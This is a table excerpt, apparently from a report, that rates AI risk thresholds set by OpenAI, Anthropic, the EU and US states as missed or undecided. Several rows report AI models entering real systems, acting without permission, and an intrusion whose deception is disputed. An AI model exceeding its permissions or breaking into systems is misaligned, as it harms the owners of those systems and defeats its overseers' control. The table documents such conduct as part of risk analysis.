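| Critical cyber capability (OpenAI, 2025) | Miss | Either OpenAI failed to notice that the research model met it, or the threshold was too high |
| Cyber operations (Anthropic, never a formal threshold) | Miss | Claude models entered real systems, and no level of hacking ability required new safeguards |
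| Long-range autonomy (OpenAI, research category) | Miss | Agents worked for days without direction, but OpenAI had set no threshold |
| AI research automation (Anthropic, 2026) | Undecided | Anthropic declared the threshold met, but no known harm has followed from faster research |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI systems (Anthropic, 2026) | Undecided | Models acted without permission, but no known case made a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
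| Persuasion (OpenAI, dropped in 2025) | Undecided | Chatbots can shift opinions in experiments, but no known harm has reached a catastrophic scale |
| Training compute, with or without revenue (EU and US states) | Undecided | Many models may exceed the EU line, and a lack of known disasters from them proves little |
| Critical safety incident (California, 2026) | Undecided | The intrusion may not have met the definition, which depends on disputed ideas of deception and risk |
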